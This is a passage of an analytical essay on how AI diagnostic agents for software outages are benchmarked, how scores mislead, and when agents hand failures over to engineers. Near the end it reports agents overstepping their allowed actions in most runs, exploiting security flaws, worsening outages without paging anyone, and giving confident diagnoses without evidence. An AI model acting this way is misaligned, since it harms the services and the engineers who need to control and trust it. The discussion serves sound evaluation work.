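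The system ranked this explanation third because only one agent proposed it. Rewarding agreement makes sense when the agents' errors are independent, but it lowers the rank of an unusual cause that most of them would never propose. For unfamiliar failures, ranking hypotheses by how easily an engineer can test them might work better.

Agents can also get hypotheses from a list of recent changes, which requires no knowledge of past failures. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes asking Claude why about 44 tests had stopped running, and Claude found that they had disappeared when somebody switched on a new feature that morning. Palcuie gives Claude a list of major changes across the company for the same purpose, though he warns that it tends to announce a root cause when it has found only three possibilities. The method fails when the faulty code is old. The bug that caused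 crashes on 22 images had been in place for weeks, and the code behind Facebook's overloaded cables was even older.

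## What a score on past incidents measures

A company choosing a diagnostic agent usually has one number to judge it by, the share of past incidents that the agent diagnosed correctly. The company wants to know what share of next year's incidents the agent will diagnose correctly, and the two shares can differ widely even if the vendor tested honestly.

In the notation of the first section, a system's accuracy is

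(1 − *p*) × *R* + *p* × *N*,

where *p* is the share of new kinds, *R* the accuracy on recorded kinds and *N* the accuracy on new ones. Suppose that *R* is 90%, *N* is 30%, and a quarter of next year's incidents will be new in kind, about the share at Microsoft. The system will then get 75% of them right. If the vendor's test contained only recorded kinds, the vendor will have reported 90%.

More generally, if new kinds make up a share *s* of the test and a share *p* of future incidents, the test overstates accuracy by

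(*p* − *s*) × (*R* − *N*).

In the example this is a quarter of 60 points, or 15 points. The error disappears if the test contains the right share of new kinds or if the system handles both kinds equally well, so it is largest for a system that relies heavily on precedents. The score can also rank two systems in the wrong order. A rival that gets 80% of recorded kinds and 65% of new ones right would score 10 points lower on the vendor's test, but next year it would get 76% of all incidents right, slightly more than the vendor's system.

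The gap between advertised and actual accuracy can widen when incidents are weighted by cost. Suppose a new kind of incident costs five times as much as a familiar one. Then 75 familiar incidents and 25 new ones cost as much as 200 familiar ones. The system correctly diagnoses, on average, 67.5 of the familiar incidents and 7.5 of the new ones, which together cost as much as 105 familiar ones. Its cost-weighted accuracy is therefore 52.5%, compared with the 90% the vendor advertised.

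This arithmetic takes *R* and *N* as given, but a test can get those wrong too.

### What the public tests contain

The shipping-service failure in the last section comes from OpenRCA, a widely used public test. To build it, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with 1,753 failure records from a telecom database, a bank and an online shop, all from an annual competition, and kept 335. They describe the failures as real-world, but Gopal and Krishnan treat them as injected.

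OpenRCA can't measure how a model handles an unlisted cause, because the prompt names every possible component and every possible reason for a failure. There are only 28 such reasons across the three systems. Xu and colleagues listed the options so that a correct answer in unusual words wouldn't count as wrong, which is reasonable. They also had three engineers check each failure and dropped 77 of 412 records because the telemetry was missing, didn't reveal a cause or contradicted the label. That makes the test fairer to the models, but it also removes the incidents in which nobody had recorded the right measurement, and a new kind of failure seems more likely than a familiar one to be among them.

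The best system in the original paper, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 11.3% of the cases. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA*, an independent leaderboard, lists only Claude Opus 4.6, at 34.9%, so newer models may well do better. Gopal and Krishnan cite RCAFlow, which turns troubleshooting documents into workflows for a model to follow, as the strongest earlier published result. It solved between 34% and 47% of the cases, depending on the system, but only 10% to 16% without its knowledge base. That knowledge base came from a file of rules distributed with OpenRCA's own agent, so much of the score depends on advice from people who knew the test. Some of that advice concerns general procedure, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from knowledge of particular faults.

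For *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) broke two demonstration systems, a web shop and a booking service, in 57 different ways to produce 754 cases. They saved what the usual diagnostic tools would have returned during each failure, so every model could choose its own queries while investigating the same incident. On average, eleven models named both the faulty component and the type of fault in 59% of the shop cases and 49% of the booking cases. The best scores were 78% and 68%. Here too, the models received lists of the allowed answers.

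ITBench-AA tests agents on failures in Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines. In May, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, reported a top score of 47% for Claude Opus 4.7. The small open model Gemma 4 31B scored 37%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 30%, at about a sixteenth of the cost per task.

*ORCA-Bench*, which Gong, Choi and colleagues developed at Traversal with Columbia University and Cornell Tech, is designed to be closer to real on-call work. According to Traversal's summary, it contains 1,079 incidents on a system of 19 small services, with 50 gigabytes of telemetry. The best models found the root cause 25% of the time, and models gave an implausible cause in up to 40% of incidents. Traversal also claims that real on-call work is harder than the test in every respect. That may be true, but Traversal sells AI for incident response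 and benefits if customers believe that general models aren't ready.

CloudIR-Bench gives models only text from public incident reports. Tran and colleagues excluded Amazon, which had published only 17 reports, and three other companies whose reports usually gave too little detail about causes and repairs. Atlassian, which makes software for office teams, supplied 429 of the 950 reports. An average over the whole collection would therefore depend heavily on how Atlassian's products fail and how its engineers write incident reports.

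A model's scores of 78% on Cloud-OpsBench and 25% on ORCA-bench can't be compared directly, because the questions and evidence differ. The odds of guessing correctly vary even within OpenRCA. Gopal and Krishnan calculate that a random choice of component and reason is right about once in 840 tries for the shop and once in 112 for the bank. None of these scores separates recorded kinds of failure from new ones, so they can't be used in the formula above.

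### Old answers that leak into the test

A model may have been trained on the answers, since CloudIR-Bench consists of public web pages and OpenRCA's data have been public since January 2025. If a model has memorised the answers to 20% of a test and can work out 30% of the rest, it scores 44%. Tran and colleagues argue that memorisation is unlikely to be the main source of their models' correct answers because the scores are low, though they can't rule it out. Low scores do rule out widespread memorisation, but a model that gets a quarter of the causes right could still have memorised several of them.

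Memorisation may also inflate *N* more than *R*. Thousands of people wrote about the DynamoDB outage of October 2025, while hardly anybody writes about a full disk, so a model is most likely to have read about the causes of the large, unusual failures in a historical test. If it remembers them, it will appear to be good at handling new kinds of failure.

An agent with tools can find the answer without having memorised it. Suppose a company tests an agent on an outage from last March and lets it search the code, tickets and dashboards as they are today. The code now includes the repair, with a comment explaining it, and somebody has retitled the ticket "Checkout down: expired certificate". Even if the company hides both, the dashboard may have a graph of certificate expiry dates that an engineer added after the outage. Volvo's researchers and ResolveAI guarded against this by restoring older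 code or cutting off later data.

The question can also include facts learned later. Tran and colleagues removed sentences that revealed a cause or repair, and tried to keep only what people knew when they first reported the incident. But in their example of customers who couldn't attach files to support requests, the summary includes the problem's duration, five and a half hours, and the fact that customers could still create requests. Nobody could have known the duration at the start, and somebody had to check which functions still worked, so a model given this summary starts with part of the investigation already done.

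Deliberate faults leave a different kind of clue, because researchers often cause them with a program such as Chaos Mesh that runs inside the system it is breaking. An account of ITBench-AA on Hugging Face reports that models lose points for naming such a program as a contributing cause alongside the official one. The models are right in a sense, because the program did cause the failure. But a real outage would involve no such program, so learning to look for one would help an agent only in tests.

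The same incident may also appear in both the examples and the test set. One fault in a shared network can produce separate reports from an email service, a file service and a calendar. If two of these are among the examples and the third is in the test set, a similarity search finds the answer at once. Tran and colleagues removed reports with the same incident number. But for their retrieval experiment, they describe using 70% of the reports as examples and the other 30% as tests, without dividing them by date, so some test incidents may have had later incidents as "precedents". As described earlier, a similar split made log anomaly detectors look nearly perfect.

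Written rules can also leak answers into the test set. Gopal and Krishnan wrote diagnostic rules for OpenRCA's telecom system after inspecting some of its failures and their causes. GPT-5.2 solved 57% of all the telecom cases with these rules and 35% without them, but those cases included the ones Gopal and Krishnan had inspected. They acknowledge this overlap, and the improvement held up when they excluded the inspected cases. The smaller gains in solved cases on the bank and on one deployment of the shop weren't statistically reliable, even with every case included.

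### What counts as a correct diagnosis

Xu and colleagues describe an OpenRCA case in which the question asked only which component of the bank's system had failed. Their agent correctly named the server Tomcat01, but concluded that the server was losing network data and possibly leaking memory, while the official label gave the reason as a slow network. The answer got full marks because the question didn't ask for the reason. A test's total score therefore depends on its share of these easier questions as well as its share of new failures. The paper's best agent correctly answered 16.8% of the questions that asked for one thing and none of those that asked for the component, the reason and the time together.

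Labels can be ambiguous even when the researchers injected the fault themselves. On one deployment of the OpenRCA shop, Gopal and Krishnan found that the half hour of telemetry for 26 of the 70 cases also contained a second fault. In 25 cases, including some of those 26, the label names a whole service but gives a reason that applies to a single container. One agent they tested, RCLAgent, named the exact component in 8 of the 70 cases, and was right in 14 when they accepted any copy of the right service. The looser answer would usually be enough for an engineer, so the official figure understates how useful this agent would be.

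Traversal, whose benchmark competes with OpenRCA, argues more broadly in *OpenRCA Isn't Root Cause Analysis* that some OpenRCA cases lack the evidence needed to identify the cause. Gopal and Krishnan's audit gives this mixed support. They found unusual measurements from the right component in 69 of the 70 cases, but such measurements may not be enough to single out one cause.

The official answers in real postmortems can be vague. In its report on an email delay in April 2022, Google wrote that a configuration change "adversely affected how Gmail manages traffic". A model that worked out which setting had changed, and why that slowed delivery, would have given a better answer than the official one, but nobody outside Google could confirm it.

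Many studies mark free-text answers with automatic measures of how closely they resemble the official ones. BERTScore, for example, uses a small language model to match the words of the two texts by their meaning in context. On CloudIR-Bench, every model's average BERTScore for root causes was between 77 and 82 out of 100 on each provider's incidents. But people who read a sample of answers from three of these models judged only about one in four correct.

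Tran and colleagues explain why a wrong answer can score well. Official accounts of a cause often have the form "A happened because of B", where A is the visible damage and B is the cause. The incident summary already describes A, so a model can repeat it and invent B. In the support-request example, the model's wrong diagnosis scored highly because both it and the official account used many of the same words about failed file uploads.

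Their results for suggested repairs are even more worrying, because the automatic measure, BERTScore, was nearly the same for two models whose repairs differed in quality. Averaged over the five providers, GPT-4.1 scored about 77.8 and the open model Qwen3-32B about 78.0. But when people read a sample of 125 repairs from each model, they judged 49 of GPT-4.1's correct and 28 of Qwen's.

A model may also reach a correct diagnosis by luck. Wang and colleagues listed the evidence needed to justify each diagnosis, allowing for different routes to it, and checked whether the models had collected it. In one case, customers of the booking service can't pay because a database behind the separate order service has stopped accepting changes. To establish this, an agent has to find out that payments depend on orders and then read the order service's logs. GPT-5 gave a correct diagnosis without complete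 evidence in 33.1% of all the shop cases and 29.4% of all the booking cases. No model correctly diagnosed more than 78% of the shop cases or 68% of the booking cases, so at least two in five of GPT-5's correct answers lacked some of the required evidence.

*DataTrace* (2026) cites two other studies with the same finding. In OpenRCA 2.0, a successor to OpenRCA that also marks the steps of a diagnosis, a large share of correct answers had no proper grounding. In a study of programming agents, up to 23.2% of successful attempts, depending on the model, followed a chaotic or unchecked route.

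An agent that names the usual cause of a symptom without checking may do well enough on familiar failures, just as an experienced engineer recognises a full disk without proving it. But it will be wrong when the symptom has a new cause. If two agents score equally on old incidents, the one that checks its answers is therefore likely to do better on new ones, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

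### One ranking for many systems

A score that combines several systems may also mislead a company. In *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say*, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) reran 16 diagnostic methods on 778 cases from 11 systems or traffic scenarios in three public collections. Most of these methods are statistical programs that rank measurements by how suspicious they look, so the exact results may not apply to language models.

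Suppose method A beats method B by 10, 12 and 14 points on three systems. Its average lead is 12 points, with a standard deviation of 2. If A instead wins by 30 and 5 points on two systems and loses by 5 on the third, its average lead is 10 points, with a standard deviation of 18. The two leads look similar on a leaderboard, but A is a safe choice for every system only in the first case. Hu and colleagues compared 23 pairs of published methods. In 15 pairs, the average lead was larger than the standard deviation, and 14 of those leads held on every system. In the other eight, the average lead was smaller than the standard deviation, and six of those leads reversed on at least one system.

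A second set of failures from the same application can change the result just as much. On failures from a demonstration web shop, the method BARO found the right service in 73.6% of cases in the first set and 14.4% in the second. The drop came from measurements of disk activity, which only the second set included. BARO ranked the database's disk activity as the most likely cause in 77 of 90 cases, whatever the fault, though the right service was still among its top three candidates 88% of the time. The second set also included one additional type of fault, but that didn't cause the drop. A company that added a few new measurements to its monitoring could see a similar drop without any new kinds of failure.

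Some published comparisons depend on details that nobody would think to report. For two of the applications, the benchmark supplies a long table of measurements and a shorter summary table. On one of these applications, the method CIRCA beats RCD by 31.5 points with the short table and loses by 9.6 with the long one. Another method, CausalRCA, stopped working when a software library it uses changed. It returned the measurements in the order of the table's columns without reporting an error, and the scoring program graded this list as a diagnosis. Hu and colleagues examined 23 papers and found none that had released enough individual results for others to check all its main comparisons.

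Simple methods are often missing from these leaderboards too. On one of the three collections, a basic correlation method that came with the data averaged 63.9%, compared with 44.5% for the best published method. A vendor's score is hard to interpret without a simple method's score beside it.

### Faults made to order

Injected faults solve several of these problems. The researchers know the cause, can choose how many faults of each type to include, and can create new cases after a model's training has ended, so the model can't have read the answers. They lose this protection for any cases they publish, but they can keep some private.

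The number of fault types is often small. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026) criticises studies that inject two or three faults into one or two systems, and reports that success on synthetic data often doesn't carry over to real systems. Wang and colleagues' 57 types are a great improvement, but they come from the official Kubernetes documentation, developer forums and earlier research, all of which are likely to be in a language model's training data. That data almost certainly covers the mechanisms, even if the cases are new.

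That limit is weaker for combinations. The 57 types form 1,596 pairs, and somebody who injects two faults at once doesn't have to know how they will interact. A computer could choose pairs at random, vary the traffic, and keep the pairs whose symptoms differ from those of either fault alone. This would produce combinations nobody had thought of, with causes the researchers still know. It wouldn't produce new mechanisms, because both faults in each pair are already on somebody's list.

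The same injected fault can also have different effects from one run to the next. A memory leak may be harmless at night and crash a service at noon, so two agents that face it at different times haven't taken the same test. Cloud-OpsBench removes this difference by using recordings, but an agent working from a recording can't try a repair or add a measurement. An engineer might do either to solve a failure that the existing telemetry doesn't explain.

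### A test on later incidents

The most informative test for a company would use its own incidents from after the system's training ended. The company would first fix the model, its instructions and its tools, and record the date. If the system uses retrieval, the company could run one copy with the corpus as it stood on that date and another that receives each new postmortem when the engineers finish it. Comparing the two would show how much adding new postmortems promptly helps.

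The company would then collect every later incident, including those that customers reported and those that nobody ever solved. Leaving out the unsolved ones would repeat OpenRCA's selection of failures with visible causes. The system's answers on unsolved incidents can't be marked right or wrong, but the company can report how many such incidents there were and how often the system named a cause. The engineers shouldn't see the system's answers during the test, because they may accept a plausible diagnosis and write it into the postmortem, making it the official answer.

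For each incident, the company would save the code, documents and tickets as they stood when the alert arrived. An agent on call keeps receiving telemetry while it works, so the test could fairly include telemetry from, say, the first 15 minutes after the alert, as long as this excludes the engineers' messages and the effects of their repairs. The system should have no access to the web, where customers may already be discussing the cause. Cloud-OpsBench's recordings show that replaying tool results is practical, although its incidents were short and planned by researchers.

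Since new kinds of failure are rare, the company could also simulate them by holding out every incident that shares a mechanism. To test the system on retry storms, it would remove all of them from the training examples and the corpus, including those that engineers had filed under "overload" or "death spiral". Removing a random tenth of the incidents wouldn't work, because other retry storms would remain. The company can't remove retry storms from the language model's general training text, so the test would measure how the system performs without the company's own precedents. That is still useful, since most failures that are new to a company are known elsewhere.

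Finally, two engineers who hadn't seen the system's answers would classify each incident as a new instance, a new combination or a new mechanism, relative to the record on the freezing date. The company would report the number of incidents and the accuracy for each group, both unweighted and weighted by cost. A wrong diagnosis that sends a team after the wrong service for an hour should count as worse than no diagnosis. Reporting how long engineers took to diagnose the incidents would also help, because a low score on new mechanisms means less if people needed three days to diagnose them.

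### How many incidents it takes

If a system gets a share *a* of *n* independent incidents right, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*).

If a system's true accuracy on new kinds of incidents is 30%, testing it on 20 of them gives a margin of error of about 20 points either way, which is hardly enough to distinguish a poor system from a mediocre one. A margin of 10 points takes 81 incidents, and a margin of 5 points takes 323. These counts cover only new kinds of incidents, so the whole test has to be much larger. The table shows what a margin of 10 points requires at a service with 54 incidents a month, the rate in Microsoft's email data.

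| Share of incidents that are new | Incidents needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 324 | 6 months |
| 15% | 540 | 10 months |
| 5% | 1,620 | 2.5 years |
| 1% | 8,100 | 12.5 years |

The first two rows are feasible for a large company. If new mechanisms make up only 1% of incidents, no single service could measure accuracy on them this way. A few cases could still refute the strong form of the claim if the system found and justified causes that nobody had described. Failures are less informative, because even 30 wrong diagnoses in a row would be compatible with a true success rate of almost 10%.

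Comparing two groups or two systems takes still more data. Suppose a system is right on 80% of incidents of recorded kinds and 70% of incidents of new kinds, and a quarter of incidents are of new kinds. The company would need about 830 incidents to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Several public tests of interactive agents are far smaller. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* gives 88 tasks for AIOpsLab, 94 for ITBench and 114 for SREGym. Gopal and Krishnan had 78 cases from their second shop deployment. When they removed a five-step procedure from the model's instructions, the model solved 22 of them instead of 11, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

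Incidents that come in bursts add less information than the same number of unrelated incidents, since a system that recognises the first of 11 similar failures will probably recognise the rest. Weighting incidents by cost reduces the information further. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of incidents is the square of the total cost divided by the sum of the squared costs. If 25 of 100 incidents each cost five times as much as each of the others, the 100 count as about 57 incidents of equal cost. In the earlier example, with 652 incidents at $10,000 and one at $20 million, the year's 653 incidents count as fewer than two, because the result depends almost entirely on whether the system diagnosed the one large outage.

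Several companies could pool their incidents, but they would have to report each company's results separately, for the reasons Hu and colleagues give. The frozen model may also be out of date before a long test ends. A company can partly solve this by saving its incidents and replaying them for each new model, provided it has kept them private and the model's developer hasn't trained on them. Publishing the postmortems helps other engineers, but it makes those incidents useless for testing any model trained afterwards.

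## Recognising an unfamiliar failure and handing it over

The example system in the last section, which was right about 90% of familiar failures and 30% of new ones, gave 25 wrong diagnoses in every 100 incidents. Any of these could lead a team to investigate the wrong service. If the system withheld its answer in those cases and called an engineer, it would be no more accurate, but it would do much less harm. However, it is difficult to identify those cases before anybody knows the cause.

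### Signs that a failure is new

One sign of an unfamiliar failure is that it lies far from every incident on record. Retrieval tools already calculate these distances, so engineers only have to choose a cut-off beyond which the tool reports a new kind of failure. To choose it, they can calculate the distance from each past incident to the nearest one with the same cause and to the nearest one with a different cause. The second distance is roughly what the tool would have found if that kind of failure had been new. If most same-cause distances are below 2 and most different-cause distances are above 3, a cut-off of 2.5 should work fairly well.

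The cut-off should apply to resemblance alone, without RCACopilot's penalty for age.

A system can also attach a confidence to each diagnosis and hand over any case where that confidence falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the system's coverage, the share of cases it answers, and should raise its accuracy on the cases it still answers. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that how well this works depends on the confidence estimates. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the example of a code-reviewing agent that assigns 70% confidence to every answer. If 70% of its answers are right, its confidence is accurate on average but useless for deciding which answers to check.

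The opposite fault is less serious. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tested language models and found that they were generally more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but their confidence percentages didn't match how often they were right. A company can work around this by using its own past incidents to choose the confidence level below which the system hands a failure over, as long as some of those incidents were new to the system.

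Abstaining also discards correct answers. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026), models chose software commands to carry out a request. On one set of requests, abstaining on the most uncertain 30% raised accuracy from 79% to 86%. Out of 100 requests, abstaining removes about 11 of the 21 errors and about 19 correct answers.

Some designs let the model decline explicitly, as with RCACopilot's "Unseen incident" option. *JustDiag!* (2026) describes a more detailed design, which records whether the evidence supports each claim, contradicts it or is insufficient, and whether the investigation ended with an answer or with unresolved doubts. An engineer who takes over can then see which causes the system has already considered. In *Causely* (2026), a vendor's study of its own product, agents recognised a healthy system more reliably when a tool explicitly returned "no active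 root cause". Accepting such a result may be easier for models than inferring it from a lack of evidence.

Engineers can also run the same diagnosis several times. If five runs give five different faulty components, that is a good reason to call somebody. Agreement is weaker evidence that the diagnosis is right, because a model can repeat the same mistake. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) therefore also measures disagreement between different models. On one set of general questions, accuracy on the 80% that the models kept rose only from 59.5% with the better signal alone to 60.2% with both combined. Different models may also share a mistake if they learned from much the same text.

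### Where to set the alarm

DeepLog, one of the log anomaly detectors described earlier, is an extreme case. According to Le and Zhang, it marks every new log message as an anomaly, which is why only 27% of its alarms on later logs from the Blue Gene/L supercomputer were genuine. On the logs from Thunderbird, it raised an alarm in every window, so its alarms did not distinguish anomalous windows from normal ones.

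New log messages are too common to be strong evidence of a failure by themselves. Le and Zhang cite a study of Microsoft's online services in which 30.3% of the logs had changed in the latest version. LogAnomaly, a related detector, is designed to match each new message to a known one with a similar meaning. On Blue Gene/L, it raised false alarms in fewer normal hours than DeepLog (45% against 56%) but missed more of the anomalies (about 20% against about 1%).

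A much better detector can still produce mostly false alarms if new kinds of failure are rare. Suppose it flags 80% of new kinds of failure and 20% of familiar ones. If 25 of 100 incidents are new, it flags 20 of them and 15 familiar ones, so 57% of its flags are right. If only five are new, it flags four of them and 19 familiar ones, so 17% are right.

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a wrong diagnosis wastes 45 minutes, while calling an engineer for a failure the system would have diagnosed correctly wastes 15. If the chance that the diagnosis is wrong is *w*, giving it wastes 45*w* minutes on average and handing over wastes 15(1 − *w*). The system should hand over whenever *w* is above 25%. If a wrong diagnosis could lead an agent to delete customers' data, and so is 20 times as harmful as an unnecessary call, the threshold drops to about 5%.

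This calculation needs a good estimate of *w*, but researchers have published few measurements of how well systems estimate it for real incidents. *PACE-LM* (2023) describes a method for cloud incidents in which a language model first judges the strength of the evidence from similar past incidents. This judgement helps produce a calibrated confidence score for a proposed cause. A failure without relevant precedents should get a low score, but the method is three years old, and later benchmarks seldom test whether a model declines to answer when it should.

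*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 benchmarks of operations work, including its own. Only ORCA-bench fully includes cases with no fault, in which the right response is to change nothing (195 of its 1,079 tasks). AIOpsLab partly includes them. Such cases penalise a model that always reports a fault, although a healthy system isn't a new kind of failure.

### A new cause behind familiar symptoms

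Every method described so far can fail on the same incident. In the earlier example of stuck email queues, a new network problem looks just like a customer's invalid setting, so the distance to the nearest past case is almost zero. Nothing points to the "Unseen incident" option, so the model gives the customer's settings as the cause, with high confidence, in all five runs.

A better confidence score wouldn't solve this. If 98 of the next 100 incidents with these symptoms come from invalid settings and two from the network problem, a perfectly calibrated system will attribute every incident to the settings with 98% confidence. It will be wrong twice, and nothing in its evidence distinguishes those two incidents from the rest. Agreement between repeated runs can even increase confidence in a wrong answer. Claude gave Palcuie the same wrong explanation of his lost-cache graph every time.

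Sometimes the evidence does distinguish the causes, but the agent misreads it. Wang and colleagues describe agents that inspected the relevant telemetry or code and still mistook a busy loop (a program endlessly repeating useless work) or an artificial delay for a server running short of resources. They give this as an example of agent error and don't estimate how often it happens.

Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, tested whether models withhold a diagnosis when the evidence can't support one. They simulated teams of AI agents that had to update a particular record, such as an order. In each failure, one component picked a reference to the wrong record, the later steps used that reference as given, and a final check found that the wrong record had changed. The failures came in pairs that differed only in which component had made the mistake. Zhu and Pu hid the data that distinguished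 the two, so both looked identical to the model. The only justified answer was "insufficient evidence", which the instructions told the models to give in such cases.

The table shows how often each model named a single origin anyway, and how often the models abstained on similar cases they could have solved. The second version of the test included an instruction to rule out the alternatives before answering.

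| Model | Unjustified answers | After ruling out alternatives | Needless abstentions | After ruling out alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% | 24.3% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A model that diagnoses faults well evidently won't always hold back when it lacks the evidence for an answer. With the full data, DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified the exact step where the fault began in 84.7% of cases, yet it never answered that it couldn't tell. No model named an origin when Zhu and Pu hid nearly all the data. The unjustified answers came when plenty of irrelevant data remained, as it usually does in a live service.

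These were synthetic failures of AI workflows, and their causes were hidden rather than new. Real incidents also seldom come with a reminder that the evidence may be insufficient. But the results suggest that a company should test abstention separately from diagnosis, since two models with similar diagnostic scores can differ greatly in how readily they abstain.

An agent that can investigate further can look for evidence that would distinguish the two causes. In the email example, it could predict that correcting the customer's settings will clear the queue within five minutes. If the queue is still full after ten, the diagnosis is probably wrong or incomplete, however confident the agent was. The agent learns this only after a repair has failed.

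Fu and colleagues check repairs in a similar way. After an agent finishes, they watch the service under fresh traffic for three minutes, and restart the affected part or trigger the fault again to see whether the repair lasts. The best model passed 64.3% of the time. An on-call system could run the same checks on its own repairs and call an engineer after the first failed check.

### What reaches the engineers

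Suppose the system recognises every case it can't solve and hands it over to engineers. Of every 100 incidents, engineers then receive 10% of the 75 familiar ones (7.5) and 70% of the 25 new ones (17.5). New kinds of failure therefore make up 70% of the incidents engineers receive, compared with 25% when they handled everything.

At the rate in Microsoft's email data, about 653 incidents a year, eight engineers sharing the work would each handle about 61 familiar incidents and 20 new ones without the system, and about six familiar and 14 new ones with it. They would get far fewer calls, but nearly all the calls the system removes are for incidents they knew how to handle.

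That may be a problem. Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, argues that engineers safely develop an intuition for how their systems behave and fail by handling routine incidents. He expects AI to shorten the average incident but make complex ones take much longer.

Kalache takes the idea from *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied how people work with machines. Automation takes over routine work and leaves operators responsible for abnormal situations, so they need more skill and training than before but get fewer chances to practise.

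His main example is from aviation, where modern turbine engines shut down in flight less than once in 100,000 hours. A pilot who flies 20,000 hours in twin-engined aircraft should therefore expect fewer than 0.4 shutdowns in a career. On TransAsia Airways Flight 235, a fault shortly after take-off left the right engine's propeller producing no thrust. The plane could have flown on its left engine, but the crew misidentified the problem, and it crashed 117 seconds after the first warning. Cloud outages rarely kill anyone, and engineers usually have more than two minutes to respond, but they too may suddenly have to take over from an automatic system in a state they have hardly ever seen.

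### Agents as first responders

Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues for handing the first response to agents anyway. He says companies built on-call work around scarce human attention. They set alert thresholds high to avoid waking engineers, so they ignore a gradual 3% rise in response time or a slightly longer queue than usual. An agent could cheaply investigate thousands of such signals, fix what it could, and page a person only for something "genuinely novel", with the evidence already collected. Tane is building a company on this idea. Anthropic already uses Claude as a first responder in one area, failures in the systems that build and test its code.

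Tane makes a good point about weak signals. Some of the failures that now leave no record might get one, and an agent might catch a new kind of failure while it is still small. But his plan depends on the agent recognising what is new, and it is least reliable at this when the symptoms are familiar. He suggests trying an agent on the team's noisiest alert for two weeks and counting how often the engineers reach a conclusion that it didn't. That would be a fair test of routine work, but an alert that everybody dismisses without reading is unlikely to produce many new kinds of failure.

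Hochstein (2026) replied a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He agrees that agents will resolve many incidents but worries about the one they can't. In his scenario, the agents attempt a repair without paging anybody, make the outage worse, and then try again. When people step in, they have to understand the original failure, the effects of every attempted repair and the behaviour of the agents, which may still be making changes.

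Hochstein sees agents as a control system, like an autopilot. A controller has to be complex to cope with many different situations, but its complexity makes the whole system harder for people to understand when it fails. AI agents may be harder still to understand because they don't approach a task as a person would. Hochstein cites a talk by OpenAI about the July incident involving Hugging Face, in which agents pursued their goals by exploiting unknown security flaws. Agents were supposed to help with new failures, but they could also increase the share of failures that are new by causing kinds that no company has recorded.

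Hochstein's scenario is a prediction, but Fu and colleagues cite two findings that make it more plausible. In one study, agents given vague instructions for operations work went beyond what they were allowed to do in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. In another, agents chose an invalid repair for 39.5% to 62.0% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly. If agents often choose an invalid repair when they know the cause, they are unlikely to do better when they have misunderstood it.

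Tane proposes that most investigations end in a suggested code change, with the evidence attached, which an engineer accepts or rejects. An agent that can only suggest changes can't make an outage worse by itself, but somebody has to be awake to approve the repair, which removes part of the benefit. Tane also allows for automatic fixes. A compromise would let agents make only changes they can undo, such as moving traffic back to an earlier version of the service, and would page an engineer as soon as one attempt fails. The engineer would also need a single switch that stops every agent from acting.

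### How well people handle new failures

Handing over a new failure helps only if people can solve it, and there is little evidence on how often they do. Chen and colleagues warn that engineers may lose time looking for a guide that doesn't exist, but they don't measure this. Facebook's engineers blamed their switches for two years before they found the real cause of the overloaded cables.

Fu and colleagues cite a direct comparison from DBA-Bench, a set of 106 database problems. Human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of them, while the best automated system repaired 17.9%. But the problems weren't chosen for being new to the administrators, who may have seen many of them before. The figures also cover repair, not just diagnosis.

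Nobody can tell whether automation with a handover beats people working alone unless someone has measured how often people solve new failures. Suppose that practised engineers working alone solve 95% of familiar failures and 60% of new ones within an acceptable time, or about 86 out of 100 incidents. The system in the earlier example solves 75 and hands over 25. If the engineers solve 60% of those 25, the total rises to 90. If lack of practice has cut their success rate to 40%, the total is 85, slightly fewer than they solved without the system.

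The break-even point in this example is 45%. The 60% may be optimistic even for engineers in full practice, because the system hands over the incidents that are too hard for it, and some of these are probably hard for everybody. But the engineers have been spared 75 incidents, so they might be better rested when the difficult ones arrive.

### Practising on staged failures

Bainbridge recommended that operators regularly take hands-on control and train in simulators, as airline pilots do. American rules require captains to have recurrent training or a proficiency check every six months, covering emergencies such as an engine failure during take-off. Kalache wants something similar for engineers. Rootly, the incident response company he works for, has partnered with Uptime Labs on simulations in which an engineer leads the response to an outage at an imaginary online shop. The engineer investigates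 with ordinary monitoring tools while language models play the chief executive and customer support.

He gives no measurements of how much such training helps with real incidents, and his employer has an interest in it. His other evidence is his experience at a software engineering school he co-founded. When Dropbox told him that the graduates it hired lacked troubleshooting experience, he gave students broken systems to repair. He is convinced that this works much better than lectures, but he reports no comparison.

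Staged failures, like all fault injection, are also limited to faults that somebody has thought of. An engineer who has rehearsed ten full-disk failures may get better only at handling full disks. Drills with randomly chosen pairs of faults would be closer to the incidents that a good diagnostic system hands over. They should also begin where a real handover would, perhaps 40 minutes into the outage, with a persuasive but wrong diagnosis from the agent and two failed repairs to untangle.

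Engineers can also practise on real incidents, which costs less than running drills. If the company in the example sent a random tenth of its familiar incidents straight to engineers, they would handle about 14 familiar incidents in every 100 instead of 7.5. Those incidents might take longer to resolve, so it would make sense to exclude severe ones. To test whether drills are worth the time, the company could give them to half of its engineers for six months, then set everyone the same unfamiliar staged failure and compare how long each group takes to find the cause.
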